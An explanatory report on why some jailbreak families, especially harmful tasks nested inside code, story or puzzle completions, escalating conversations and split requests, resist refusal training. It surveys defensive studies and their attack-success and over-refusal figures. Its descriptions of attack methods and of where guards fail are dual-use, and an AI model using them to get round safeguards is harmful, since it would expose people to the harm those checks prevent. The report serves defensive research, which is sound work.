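# Why some attack families resist data-driven refusal training

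## What refusal training teaches and what a single-request check can see

Refusal training teaches a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse to help with harmful tasks. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with useful answers. When someone finds a way around the refusals (a "jailbreak"), developers add examples of the new trick and train again. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, call this the most commonly used approach to making models safe.

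More refusal training examples stop some attacks but have little effect on others. Three families seem especially resistant: harmful tasks nested inside other tasks, harm built up over the turns of one conversation, and harmful tasks split into separately harmless requests. Whether more data can stop them depends on what the training changes in a model and how much of the evidence of harm the model has when it decides whether to refuse.

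### How a model learns to refuse

A language model's first and longest stage of training teaches it to predict text by continuing documents of every sort, which gives it no settled habit of refusing requests. It learns to refuse in post-training, when developers turn it into an assistant.

The plainest method is supervised fine-tuning, which is training by imitation. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes it, the developer gives the model a prompt with a target response and adjusts the model's parameters to make that response more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as a weighted sum over two sets of examples, given here in slightly simplified notation:

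$$L = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(x, \text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(x, \text{answer})$$

Here x is a prompt, ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model gives the target response less probability, and the weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the harmless examples drop out, and a model could score perfectly by refusing everything. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call this the trivial solution to harmlessness. The harmless examples force the model to find some difference between them and the harmful ones. The formula doesn't specify which difference, so the model can rely on a telltale word if it separates the two sets well enough.

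Developers can also change what the model imitates. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) distinguishes training on refusals alone from training on examples where written reasoning comes before the safety decision. A model trained on refusals alone has to decide whether to refuse in the opening words of its reply. Writing out its reasoning lets it assess the request first.

Each example in preference training contains two responses to the same prompt, such as a refusal and a harmful answer, and a label for the better one. *RISA* (2026) describes two ways of learning from these pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict which response people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

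Adversarial training adds a search for failures. Shah and colleagues describe it as a loop of finding inputs that make the model misbehave and then training it to behave correctly on them. Either people or another model can do the searching. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a large example. OpenAI trained an attacking model alongside a group of defending models, rewarding the attacker for causing a genuine failure and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their original task. It then used the finished attacker to generate training material for GPT-5.6. GPT-Red deals mainly with prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file that a model will read, rather than with users who ask for harmful help. The loop is the same in both cases, and it produces more training examples, chosen because the current model gets them wrong.

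### Guard models

A guard model does a narrower job and never replies to the user. It reads a piece of text and outputs a label. Ordinary software then uses the label to let the text through, block it or send it to a slower check.

Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical guard model. The team fine-tuned general-purpose language models on more than 1.19 million labelled samples. Given a safety policy and the surrounding dialogue, the guard labels the user's latest query or the assistant's response as safe, unsafe or controversial. Content is controversial if its harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. An operator can run the guard in a strict mode that treats controversial content as unsafe, or a loose mode that treats it as safe. The training data includes pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with nearly the same wording, so that the guard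 does not learn to treat a verb like "make" as a sign of danger.

A model's own refusal is part of the text it writes, so the same system both does the work and judges whether to do it. A separate guard model can wait for the answer and read it along with the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guards that read only the prompt, guards that read only the output, and "exchange" classifiers that judge the output in the context of the conversation. Guards and models tend to make somewhat different mistakes, which is why Shah and colleagues recommend combining methods. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains its model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers for this reason. In use, a fast classifier screens conversations by topic, and a slower reasoning model examines whatever the classifier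 flags.

Guards and refusals still have a common origin. Both come from labelled examples, and both can only use the text that someone feeds them.

### Two error rates that pull against each other

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful result. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests or conversations that a system refuses or flags. Either rate alone is of little use for judging a system, since one that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

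Many guard models let the operator adjust the tradeoff between missing attacks and blocking innocent users. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) treats the guard's decision as a statistical test between two hypotheses, "content is safe" and "content is unsafe". The guard computes a probability that the text is unsafe, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the system blocks. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. The model's own refusals have no such adjustable threshold by default, although the weight α controls a similar tradeoff during training. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra something similar by training it with a second, more conservative refusal boundary that the company can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk.

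Changing only how readily a model refuses trades harmful answers for refusals of harmless requests, or the reverse. A better rule for deciding what to refuse can reduce both errors, and developers hope that more and better examples will teach the model one. Telling these two kinds of change apart requires measuring both errors, so Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports harmless-response rates and over-refusal rates together for Claude Opus 5.

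Each number also depends heavily on what a study counts, so percentages from the following three sources are not directly comparable. Cunningham and colleagues count a response as harmful when it meets at least half as many items on a marking scheme as the response of a model without safeguards. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, count a success only when the attacker has obtained every piece that the harmful task needs. In one of OpenAI's tests, the attacker gets several attempts, and the model passes only if all of them fail.

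False positive rates also depend on which harmless requests are tested. For one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the guards would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, most of which have nothing to do with weapons or similar topics. Sun and colleagues therefore split harmless traffic into matched controls, which are harmless users' requests for the same capability an attacker seeks, and background, which is everything else. The overall false positive rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their share of traffic, so a large background group can hide frequent refusals of matched controls. If one harmless request in a thousand were a matched control, a filter that refused half of the matched controls and no background requests would have an overall rate of only 0.05%.

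### What more examples cannot change

A refusal rule, whether it sits inside the model or in a guard, is a function. Write x for everything the rule reads when it decides, and f for the rule:

$$f(x) \in \{\text{answer}, \text{refuse}\}$$

Real systems have options in between, such as answering in general terms without the dangerous detail, but two outcomes are enough here. The methods described so far (more examples, a different α, written reasoning, preference pairs and adversarial loops) all improve f without adding anything to x.

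When an attacker and a harmless user send the same x, the rule must treat them alike. If it refuses x with probability r, the attack success rate on a single try is 1 − r for those inputs, and the false positive rate is r. These add up to 1 whatever r is, so training cannot change the sum. As Sun and colleagues put it for split tasks, better classification of the current request alone cannot resolve the ambiguity.

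The argument applies only when the attacker's request is identical to the harmless one. If they differ at all, the model may learn during training to detect the difference and use it.

### Three ways to miss a harmful request

A rule can therefore fail for different reasons, as a toy example shows. A newspaper's assistant helps readers with the crossword but must not reveal the answer to clue 17, because that clue carries a prize.

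Suppose the developers trained the model to refuse requests for clue 17, using hundreds of examples, all in English. A reader asks for clue 17 in Portuguese and gets the answer. This is a coverage gap. The reader asked openly, but the training data contained nothing similar enough to the request. Adding some Portuguese examples would probably fix it.

Another reader asks for the answer to the clue whose number is 3 × 4 + 5. The message contains everything the assistant needs, but the assistant has to do the sum before it can recognise the request. If it decides first and calculates afterwards, it reveals the prize word. This is an inference gap, a failure to work out harm that the input contains. Extra examples help here only if they teach the assistant to do the sum before deciding; a thousand copies of "3 × 4 + 5" teach it only that one string. A guard that reads the answer might do better,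 because by then the assistant has done the sum and written out the prize word.

A third reader asks for a five-letter word meaning "harbour", which is clue 17, but doesn't mention a crossword. A contestant could have sent this message, and so could a poet who needs a word for a line about the sea. This is an information gap, because the input doesn't contain what makes the request harmful. The poet is the contestant's matched control, and since their messages are the same, the assistant has to help both or neither.

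This reference's division into coverage, inference and information gaps is not standard, but the literature has a similar concept for each. Researchers call attacks unlike the training data "out-of-distribution", which corresponds roughly to a coverage gap. Wang and colleagues ask whether such attacks are beyond a refusal-trained model's capability or the model fails to use knowledge it already has. The second is close to an inference gap. The ambiguity that Sun and colleagues describe is an information gap.

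Coverage and inference gaps overlap. An assistant that reads Portuguese well arguably had all it needed, so its failure could also be called an inference gap. It is useful to classify a failure by whether more examples of the same kind or more reasoning before the decision would fix it. The information gap is easier to distinguish because neither remedy can close it. However, that gap depends on what the rule reads, which a developer can change.

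### Four scopes of input, and the meaning of "per-request"

Shah and colleagues say a misuse detector might use the user's prompt, the model's response, the earlier part of the interaction, the user's past interactions, other users' past interactions, and background information about the user. These inputs give four scopes of traffic, each containing the one before.

| Scope | What the rule reads | What might give the crossword contestant away |
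|---|---|---|
| Current message | The latest message and anything attached to it | The message mentions the prize |
| Whole conversation | Also the earlier messages and answers | Ten minutes ago the reader asked about the contest rules |
| All conversations of one account | Also the account's other conversations | Last week the reader asked how to enter |
| All accounts | Also everyone else's traffic | Hundreds of readers want the same word on the morning the puzzle appears |

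Widening the scope can turn an information gap into an inference gap, because the evidence is now present and the rule only has to combine it. The evidence also tends to get weaker further down the table. If many people ask for the same word, the word is probably a clue, but any one of them could still be a poet with an innocent reason for asking.

Services already work at several of these scopes. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the whole conversation can reveal the user's intent but typically no single message does. It also runs a safeguard that combines safety signals from different conversations. Shah and colleagues list privacy, computing expense and delay among the drawbacks of wider reading. An account is also not the same thing as a person. Sun and colleagues distinguish the requests that a service can link to one another from the requests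 whose answers reach the same recipient, and the two groupings need not match.

"Per-request" and its near-synonym "stateless" are each used for more than one of these scopes. OpenAI's developer guide calls each text generation request "independent and stateless", but a request can include the earlier messages of the conversation. Anthropic's guide also calls its interface stateless, so developers must send the full conversation history every time. A filter that reads one such request might therefore be reading fifty turns. Sun and colleagues use "stateless" much more narrowly, for a safeguard that decides from the current request alone, without any history. Qwen3Guard falls in between, because it labels the latest query but also reads the dialogue around it.

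From here on, a request is the current message and anything attached to it. A single-request check is a decision by the model or a guard to answer or refuse based only on the current request. The guard may also read the answer, provided the answer depends only on that request. A system that also uses earlier messages, other conversations or other accounts to decide is a stateful monitor, even if the earlier messages arrive together with the current one. A chat model that considers the whole conversation when it refuses therefore does more than a single-request check, although it may have learned to refuse from single-message examples.

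## Which attacks more refusal examples do stop

Many jailbreaks state the harmful request outright and change only what surrounds it. The attacker might add a fictional scene, a persona that supposedly never refuses, a string of meaningless characters or a long list of innocent tasks. Refusal training may have covered the request but not these additions, a coverage gap that more examples should close. More examples do largely stop these attacks, and recent methods need very few.

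### Training on thousands of disguises

*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024), an early large experiment, collected the disguises that ordinary people had invented for harmful requests. The researchers used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in about 16,850 prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, then grouped those tactics into 5,688 kinds. An earlier method, Rainbow Teaming, had filled a grid of attack styles and risk categories with machine-written prompts. Jiang and colleagues took their styles from what users had tried, then had language models rewrite plain harmful requests using two to seven tactics at a time.

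The WildJailbreak dataset pairs 262,000 prompts with target responses. It contains plain harmful requests, disguised versions of them, and harmless look-alikes of both. A plain look-alike might use an alarming word or touch on a sensitive topic, while a disguised one asks a harmless question using the same tactics as a real attack. The target for each disguised harmful request is the refusal written for its plain version.

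The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small model by today's standards, on 300,000 general examples plus 50,000 from each of the four groups. They also trained versions without some of the groups. In the table, the first three columns of figures show the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the last shows the percentage of disguised harmless requests that the model refused. "DAN" stands for "Do Anything Now", a set of human-written jailbreak templates that Jiang and colleagues took from another source.

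| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests | New WildJailbreak attacks | DAN templates | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| Older public datasets | 66.0 | 67.7 | 27.3 | 0.4 |
| Plain groups only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Disguised groups only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Harmful groups only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |
| All four groups | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |

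Training on all four groups almost entirely stopped attacks built from the same pool of tactics. A model trained only on plain examples refused nearly every plain harmful request but still complied with 57.5% of the disguised ones. A model trained only on disguised prompts answered about a fifth of the plain harmful requests.

Resistance to the DAN templates improved least. They succeeded 14.0% of the time against the best 7B model, compared with 1.7% for the researchers' own held-out attacks, so the training only partly carried over to disguises from a new source. Transfer was also limited in the other direction. The older public datasets included DAN prompts, and the model trained on them resisted DAN templates fairly well but remained almost as vulnerable as before to the attacks in WildJailbreak.

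The harmless examples reduced over-refusal and also helped the model stop DAN attacks, which succeeded 14.0% of the time with the full mix and 36.7% without those examples. The full mix is twice as large, but the extra half contains no refusals. Without the harmless examples, the model learned to treat a disguise as a sign of danger. It refused 54.4% of disguised harmless requests but only 10.0% of undisguised look-alikes, close to the 8.8% for the full mix. Harmless disguised prompts may make the disguise useless as a clue, so that the model has to judge the request underneath. Judging that request is the kind of better rule, described in the previous section, that reduces both errors at once.

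Jiang and colleagues also found that the number of safety examples mattered. Only 2,000 produced a large gain, but it took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples, for the model to handle more than 95% of test prompts properly. That figure is the average of its rates of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

### One example of each attack

Developers rarely know the next disguise in advance, so Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, asked how few examples a defence needs once an attack has appeared. They tested six strategies:

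- role-play that an attacking model refines over repeated attempts
- a harmful request nested in a code or table completion task
- an instruction to attach a warning instead of refusing
- a long prompt filled with examples of compliance
- a conversation that escalates gradually
- a request written in code, such as a substitution cipher

The researchers gave the defence as little as one successful attack for each strategy. A language model then tried to write 1,000 variants of it, aimed at different harmful goals. Of the five ways they compared of using these examples, fine-tuning a guard model that reads the input worked best. It cut the attack success rate by 99.6% of its original value on new attacks of the same form, and by 93.6% on altered forms, such as a different cipher or a different kind of text to complete. These figures are averages over three target models and all the strategies,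 so the defence may have improved much less against some strategies than others.

The variants accounted for much of the gain. When the researchers filled the training set by repeating the observed examples, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the original and altered forms. With 1,000 attempted variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Text-matching filters, which stuck more closely to the observed wording, did well on attacks in their original form, but their performance dropped much more than the fine-tuned guard's when the form changed.

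Two of the six strategies belong to families that this report treats as resistant (nested tasks and multi-turn attacks), and the guard was trained on both. Training examples can still help against the nested attacks because the harmful request appears as text inside the code or table, though sometimes misspelled or translated. For the escalating conversations, the generated training examples were whole conversations, so a guard trained on them no longer checks only single requests. Developers can also add multi-turn refusals to the model's own training. An attack's family therefore isn't enough to tell whether more data can stop it.

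Rapid response also needs someone to notice the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can review answers after the model sends them and recognise the harmful ones. They add that the approach suits misuse in which each failure does little damage, because a single very dangerous answer could do its harm before a patch arrives. Reviewers face a different problem when an attacker splits a task into parts, because each answer looks acceptable on its own.

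### Teaching the model to ignore the disguise

WildJailbreak reused the refusal of a plain request as the target for its disguised version. Consistency training turns that shortcut into the whole method. Write p for a plain harmful request and w(p) for the same request inside a disguise, or wrapper. The aim is for the refusal rule f to give the same result for both:

$$f(w(p)) = f(p)$$

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways to train a model to respond to a wrapped prompt w(p) as it does to the original prompt p. In the first, the developer records the model's response y to p, then fine-tunes the model to give y in response to w(p). The model generates the refusals used for training, so nobody has to write them.

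The second way works on the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it reads a prompt. The training penalises the squared distance between the activations for w(p) and those that the original model had for p:

$$\text{average over layers and shared tokens of } \lVert h(w(p)) - h_{\text{original}}(p) \rVert^2$$

Only the tokens that both prompts have in common at the end count, since the wrapper's tokens have no counterpart in the plain request.

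For training, Irpan and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in several ways and kept only the cases where the model refused the plain version but answered the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They tested each model on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on its own refusals cut the attack success rate from 67.8% to 2.9% on the ClearHarm test set and from 47.2% to 8.4% on WildguardTest. Matching the activations reduced the rates only to 52.2% and 24.0%.

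Fixed test sets can make a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker who fails will try something else. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, therefore trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. For every harmful goal, the attacker ran eight sessions of up to five attempts, learning from the replies, and the attack counted as a success if any attempt worked.

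They also changed the training. In the older method, the model imitates a response recorded in advance. In the on-policy version, it writes its own response to the wrapped prompt at every step, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, scores that response token by token:

$$\delta_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid w(p), y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{original}}(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})$$

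Here π is the probability a model gives to the next token, and y with the subscript < t is the response so far. If the model being trained starts to comply, the score δ is large, because the frozen copy gave a refusal high probability at that point. Training lowers δ, so the model gets corrections on the mistakes it currently makes.

On the fixed attacks the two methods were nearly indistinguishable, with at most about 4% succeeding. The adaptive attacker separated them:

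| Model | No added training | Older consistency training | On-policy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The zero for gpt-oss-20b under the older method is unimpressive because the training largely broke the model. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 62.6% to 3.5%. The on-policy version did much less damage to gpt-oss-20b, but "minimal" understates its effect on Qwen3-8B, which fell from 80.8% to 59.2% on a mathematics test and from 57.1% to 37.9% on GPQA-Diamond.

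All the jailbreaks in the training data were role-play or invented scenarios, and the adaptive attacker started from examples of the same kind. The near-zero rates are therefore strong evidence that the training works against new wordings and new harmful goals within this family of attacks, but weaker evidence that it works against other families.

### Thirty examples and a frozen model

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) needs still less data. It leaves all the model's original parameters unchanged and adjusts some of its attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. The method learns which 20% of the heads to adjust and, for each one, a small function that scales its output by a factor between one fifth and five, depending on the prompt. The adjustment applies only while the model reads the prompt, but its effects persist into the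 reply.

The smallest training set had 15 harmless prompts and 15 harmful ones. Five of the harmful prompts were plain requests, five were human-written jailbreaks, and five contained character strings found by an optimisation method called GCG. The researchers tested five models on 2,115 new harmful prompts from nine types of attack, six of which were not in the training set. The models rejected 96.58% of these prompts on average, up from about 71% before this training. With 120 training examples, they rejected 99.05%.

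In two models, the human-written jailbreaks took the most refusal examples to stop, even though the training set included some of them. DeepSeek-7B rejected 72.8% of these jailbreaks with 30 examples and 98.7% with 120, while OpenChat-3.5 went from 74.0% to 94.5%. This improvement would be expected if the earlier failures came from a gap in the training data's coverage.

Obidov and colleagues ran a harder test, training on 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless prompts, with no disguised attacks. They then let two automated attacks adapt to each defended model. The models rejected 85.23% of these attacks on average, compared with about 59% without the defence. The attack that optimises character strings failed 89% of the time, and the one that rewrites the prompt in fluent language failed 82% of the time. Training on plain examples can therefore partly protect against disguised attacks,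 in contrast to the WildJailbreak result. The results probably differ partly because Jiang and colleagues were teaching refusal to a model that had not yet become an assistant, while Obidov and colleagues started from finished chat models that already refused most plain requests.

### Why a changed wrapper is a weak defence for the attacker

These methods work in very different ways, but those that alter the model all build on a refusal it has learned, or is learning, for the plain request. The wrapped prompt still contains that request, so the whole prompt provides enough evidence to refuse, and training only has to stop the surrounding text from interfering. Many wrappers interfere in similar ways, so a few examples can cover a large number of them.

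Consistency training teaches the model to repeat whatever it does with the plain request, so the model must already behave well there. Irpan and colleagues state this assumption and warn that the method could equally make a model consistently unsafe. If someone applied it to one piece of a split task, the model would answer the plain request helpfully, and the training would teach it to keep giving that answer in every wrapper.

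### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

Wang and colleagues ran a best-of-N test to find out whether refusal-trained models lack the knowledge to refuse unfamiliar attacks or just fail to use it. They gave one version of Llama 3.1 8B plain refusal training on 800 harmful requests and another version the same training on 5,000, then attacked both with four kinds of jailbreak that the training had not included. A standard test scores the single response the model gives when it always chooses the most probable next token. Wang and colleagues instead drew up to 128 varied responses to each attack and scored the best one.

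With 128 responses, the attack success rate fell by 60% on average. It fell below 10% for two of the four attacks, a collection of human-written jailbreaks and one that has the model pretend to communicate in cipher. The other two, which put the request in the past tense or argue for it persuasively, remained more effective, and the larger training set made the most difference against them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model knows enough about safety to handle unfamiliar attacks, but that training on bare refusals does not consistently bring out that knowledge.

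The test is generous, however. Suppose one safe response among the N is enough, which is the natural reading of "best of N". If the model responds safely with probability q on each draw, the attack survives all N draws with probability

$$(1-q)^N$$

For q = 0.02 and N = 128, this is about 7.5%. A model that complies 98 times out of 100 would therefore appear to resist more than 90% of attacks. A confused reply with no harmful content might also count as safe. The result shows that the model can produce safe responses, but it can't show that the model understood the attack each time it produced one.

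A look inside the model gives the conclusion some independent support. When Wang and colleagues plotted its internal representations of different prompts, ordinary harmful requests formed a group well apart from harmless ones. The unfamiliar jailbreaks did not join that group and overlapped with the harmless prompts. They connect this to a standard bound from learning theory, which they give in an informal version:

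$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \le \epsilon_{\text{familiar}} + d + \lambda$$

The model's error on new attacks is at most the sum of its error on familiar attacks, the distance d between its representations of new and familiar attacks, and a term λ that training cannot remove. More examples of familiar attacks reduce the first term. They help with a new attack only if the model also learns to represent it like the familiar ones, and training on refusals that always open with the same apology does little to teach this. Wang and colleagues therefore train the model to reason before it decides whether to refuse. A related method, Answer-Then-Check training, has the model draft an answer and then judge it, which matters more for nested tasks.

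### How much of the remaining weakness comes from the data

If knowledge is mostly present, which attacks still succeed should depend heavily on the safety data. The WildJailbreak experiments allow a fairly clean comparison because they varied the safety data while keeping the base model and general training data the same. Across the different selections from WildJailbreak, the success rate of DAN templates ranged from 14.0% to 49.3%. With the full selection, moving from a 7B to a 13B base model lowered the rate only from 14.0% to 10.7%, so for this attack the choice of examples mattered much more than nearly doubling the model's size.

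Irpan and colleagues' results are less consistent. They trained Gemma 3 4B once on its own responses to plain requests and once on responses from Gemma 2, an older model. ClearHarm attacks succeeded 33.7% of the time after training on the model's own responses and 3.9% after training on Gemma 2's. On WildguardTest the rates were close, at 20.3% and 18.7%. The starting model also matters. After the same self-training, only 2.1% of ClearHarm attacks succeeded against the smaller Gemma 2 2B. A developer can't assume that the same training method will leave two models with the same weaknesses, or with equally few.

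### The price in refused harmless requests

Irpan and colleagues measured how often models refused harmless prompts that look harmful, using the plain questions in XSTest and the disguised harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show that a model with a low attack success rate can also refuse many harmless prompts.

| Training | ClearHarm attacks that succeed | XSTest prompts refused | Disguised harmless prompts refused |
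|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 67.8% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| Consistency of responses | 2.9% | 22.1% | 26.9% |
| Consistency of activations | 52.2% | 18.6% | 4.8% |
| Preference training (direct preference optimisation) | 3.5% | 16.3% | 36.2% |
| Imitating an older model's responses | 11.2% | 17.4% | 12.5% |

The two methods that stopped the most attacks also made the model refuse more than a quarter of the disguised harmless prompts. The sets are small, at 86 and 105 prompts, so a handful of responses shifts these rates by several points, but the increase from 1.9% is too large to dismiss. It probably happened because every wrapped prompt in this training ended in a refusal. Jiang and colleagues got a similar result when they left out the harmless groups, probably for the same reason. Irpan and colleagues did not try to limit over-refusal, and they expect adding suitable harmless examples would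 fix it. The WildJailbreak results support this expectation, since the model trained on the full mix refused only 1.6% of such prompts.

Fine-tuning on very little data can make models answer far fewer harmless prompts. When Obidov and colleagues fully fine-tuned their five models on the same 30 examples that AttentionSwitch used, the models rejected 96.14% of attacks, almost the same as with AttentionSwitch, but answered only 24.64% of ordinary harmless prompts. With AttentionSwitch they answered 97.68%, compared with about 99% before any defence. They also refused 10.08% of XSTest prompts, up from about 8.6%. Increasing AttentionSwitch's examples from 30 to 120 stopped more attacks but raised the XSTest refusal rate to 13.04%.

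Peng and colleagues adjusted their guard's threshold after training so that it would block harmless traffic at the same rate as before. With this adjustment, refusals on WildChat rose only slightly. But WildChat is an easy test because its publishers had already filtered out inappropriate content.

XSTest is harder, with questions such as "How do I shoot a goal in football?" A model can learn to answer this question because the words "a goal in football" show that it is harmless. A matched control for a real attack may not contain any such words, and these test sets were not designed to measure how often a model refuses such controls.

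## Harmful tasks nested inside other tasks

In a nested task, the attacker puts a harmful inner task inside an ordinary outer one, such as continuing a story, filling in a table, solving a puzzle or completing a program. The attacker arranges the two so that completing the outer task correctly also completes the inner one.

The crossword assistant must not reveal clue 17. A reader pastes in a short program that prints the finished crossword, with one line missing, and asks the assistant to supply the line. The reader never asks for clue 17, and the request looks like one for help with code, which is usually harmless. But the only line that makes the program work contains the prize word. The assistant can see the rest of the grid, so it could discover this if it worked out what the finished program would print before agreeing to complete it.

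Unlike a role-play disguise, a nested task may not contain the harmful request as a readable sentence. This is a problem for consistency training that matches activations, because a deeply nested request might share no closing tokens with its plain version.

An attacker can also put one outer task inside another. With 20 kinds of outer task nested up to three deep, there are 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 arrangements before any change in wording. No training set will hold them all, so a model that learns to refuse each arrangement separately will always have gaps. The number of arrangements hardly matters if the model instead learns to work out the inner task before deciding whether to refuse.

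### Nesting and model size

Larger models should be better at reasoning, so they might also be better at spotting nested harm. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a new defence, but its results also bear on this question. It reports attacks on a range of open models with seven kinds of jailbreak. One was ReNeLLM, an automated attack that rewrites a harmful request and nests it in a scenario. The other six were a role-play persona, prompts found by evolutionary search, ciphers, optimised character strings, a set of jailbreak templates, and translation into other languages.

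The table shows the share of attacks that Qwen3 models of different sizes resisted without any added defence. The last column averages the six attacks other than ReNeLLM.

| Model size (parameters) | Nested attacks resisted | Other attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 32% | 56% |
| 1.7 billion | 10% | 50% |
| 4 billion | 19% | 62% |
| 8 billion | 10% | 76% |
| 14 billion | 24% | 81% |
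| 32 billion | 30% | 88% |

The largest model resisted most of the other attacks but did no better against nesting than the smallest. This may be because a more capable model is also better at carrying out the outer task, although Dang and colleagues did not test that explanation. Nesting was the most successful attack on six of the nine models in this part of the study, but the role-play persona worked every time on Gemma 3 4B, and ciphers worked every time on three older models.

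The defence, TERM, changes no parameters. It compares how widely the model spreads its attention while writing with how widely it did so while reading the prompt. When the spread stays unusually high, TERM shrinks or even reverses the change that one layer makes to the model's internal state. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised resistance to nested attacks from 3% to 98%, while refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts fell from 5.0% to 0.6%. This suggests the model could already refuse the nested requests. But resistance rose only from 10% to 14% on Qwen3-8B, and fell from 24% to 21% on Qwen3-14B. Dang and colleagues did not test TERM against attackers who adapt to it, leaving that for future work.

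### Answering first and judging afterwards

Training on bare refusals makes a model decide before it has worked anything out. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, reverse the order. Their Answer-Then-Check training teaches a model to take three steps:

1. In hidden reasoning, summarise the answer it would give, in one to five sentences.
2. Check the summary against written safety policies.
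3. Send the user either the full answer or a refusal.

An attacker can hide a harmful request inside layers of other tasks, but an answer that fulfills it usually has to state the harmful content. The model therefore checks its own draft instead of the prompt.

Training examples of this kind need harmful draft answers, which most models refuse to write. Cao and colleagues got them from Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed refusals from its training data. Other models then summarised the drafts and explained which policy each broke. The dataset has about 80,000 examples, including harmful and harmless ones in both plain and disguised form. About 63,000 use prompts from WildJailbreak, and nearly all the rest come from three automated attacks, none of which is ReNeLLM.

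The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the full set, on the WildJailbreak part alone, and, for comparison, on WildJailbreak's original 262,000 examples with ordinary responses. They tested two nesting attacks that the training had not included. ReNeLLM adapts its prompts to the model's replies, while DeepInception uses a fixed template that puts the request inside several layers of fiction. The figures are attack success rates as judged by Llama Guard, Meta's guard model.

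| Added training | ReNeLLM (adaptive) | DeepInception (fixed template) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 63% |
| WildJailbreak, ordinary responses (262,000) | 45% | 5% |
| WildJailbreak, Answer-Then-Check (63,000) | 26% | 2% |
| Full Answer-Then-Check set (80,000) | 15% | 2% |

Training on ordinary refusal data almost stopped the layered-fiction attack, even though the data didn't include the attack's template. The model's vulnerability to this attack was mostly due to a gap in training coverage, much like the gap in disguised prompts that WildJailbreak was built to fill. Against ReNeLLM, the same data only halved the success rate. Teaching the model to draft a response and then check it lowered the rate further with a quarter as many examples, so the form of the response mattered more than the number of prompts.

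More varied examples also helped. The extra 17,000 came from attacks that persuade, refine or fill in templates, yet they cut ReNeLLM's success rate from 26% to 15%. The exact rates depend on the grader. With a classifier from HarmBench, another set of safety tests, the four rates were 74%, 24%, 7% and 3%, in the same order.

The model's check of its own draft can also fail. Cao and colleagues found that a model wrote a harmful summary and then passed it as safe on 0.3% of prompts under DeepInception and on 8% under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewording the request. Layers of fiction seem to have little effect once the model has a draft to check, but careful rewording can make the draft itself look acceptable.

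The model's average rate of acceptable responses rose slightly, from 92.9% to 94.5%, on three sets of harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals. But its average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 78.0% to 75.5%, and a set of mathematics problems took 77 seconds to run instead of 58. The operator must also keep the hidden summaries from users, because some summaries contain the harmful answer in brief. Cao and colleagues report that 500 examples work about as well as the whole set, but they did not include ReNeLLM in the tests for that result.

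### Restating the request

Having a model restate the request plainly is another way to make it do the work before the decision. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) observe that a model may refuse a request in one form and comply with it in another. They want a model that responds safely to one form to respond safely to every form with the same meaning. Consistency training has the same aim, but its wrappers mostly leave the request readable, while Broomfield and colleagues use forms that a model must decode, such as ciphers, other languages and pictures of words.

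In one experiment, six models received 500 harmful instructions, both as plain text and as images. Some versions used a colour code that the model had to solve to recover the sentence. GPT-4o gave at least partly harmful responses to 10% of the plain instructions and to 50% of those in colour code spread over several images. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the rate was 3% for plain text and 72% when the words appeared in a single image. These models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the comparison is still useful because only the form of the instructions changed.

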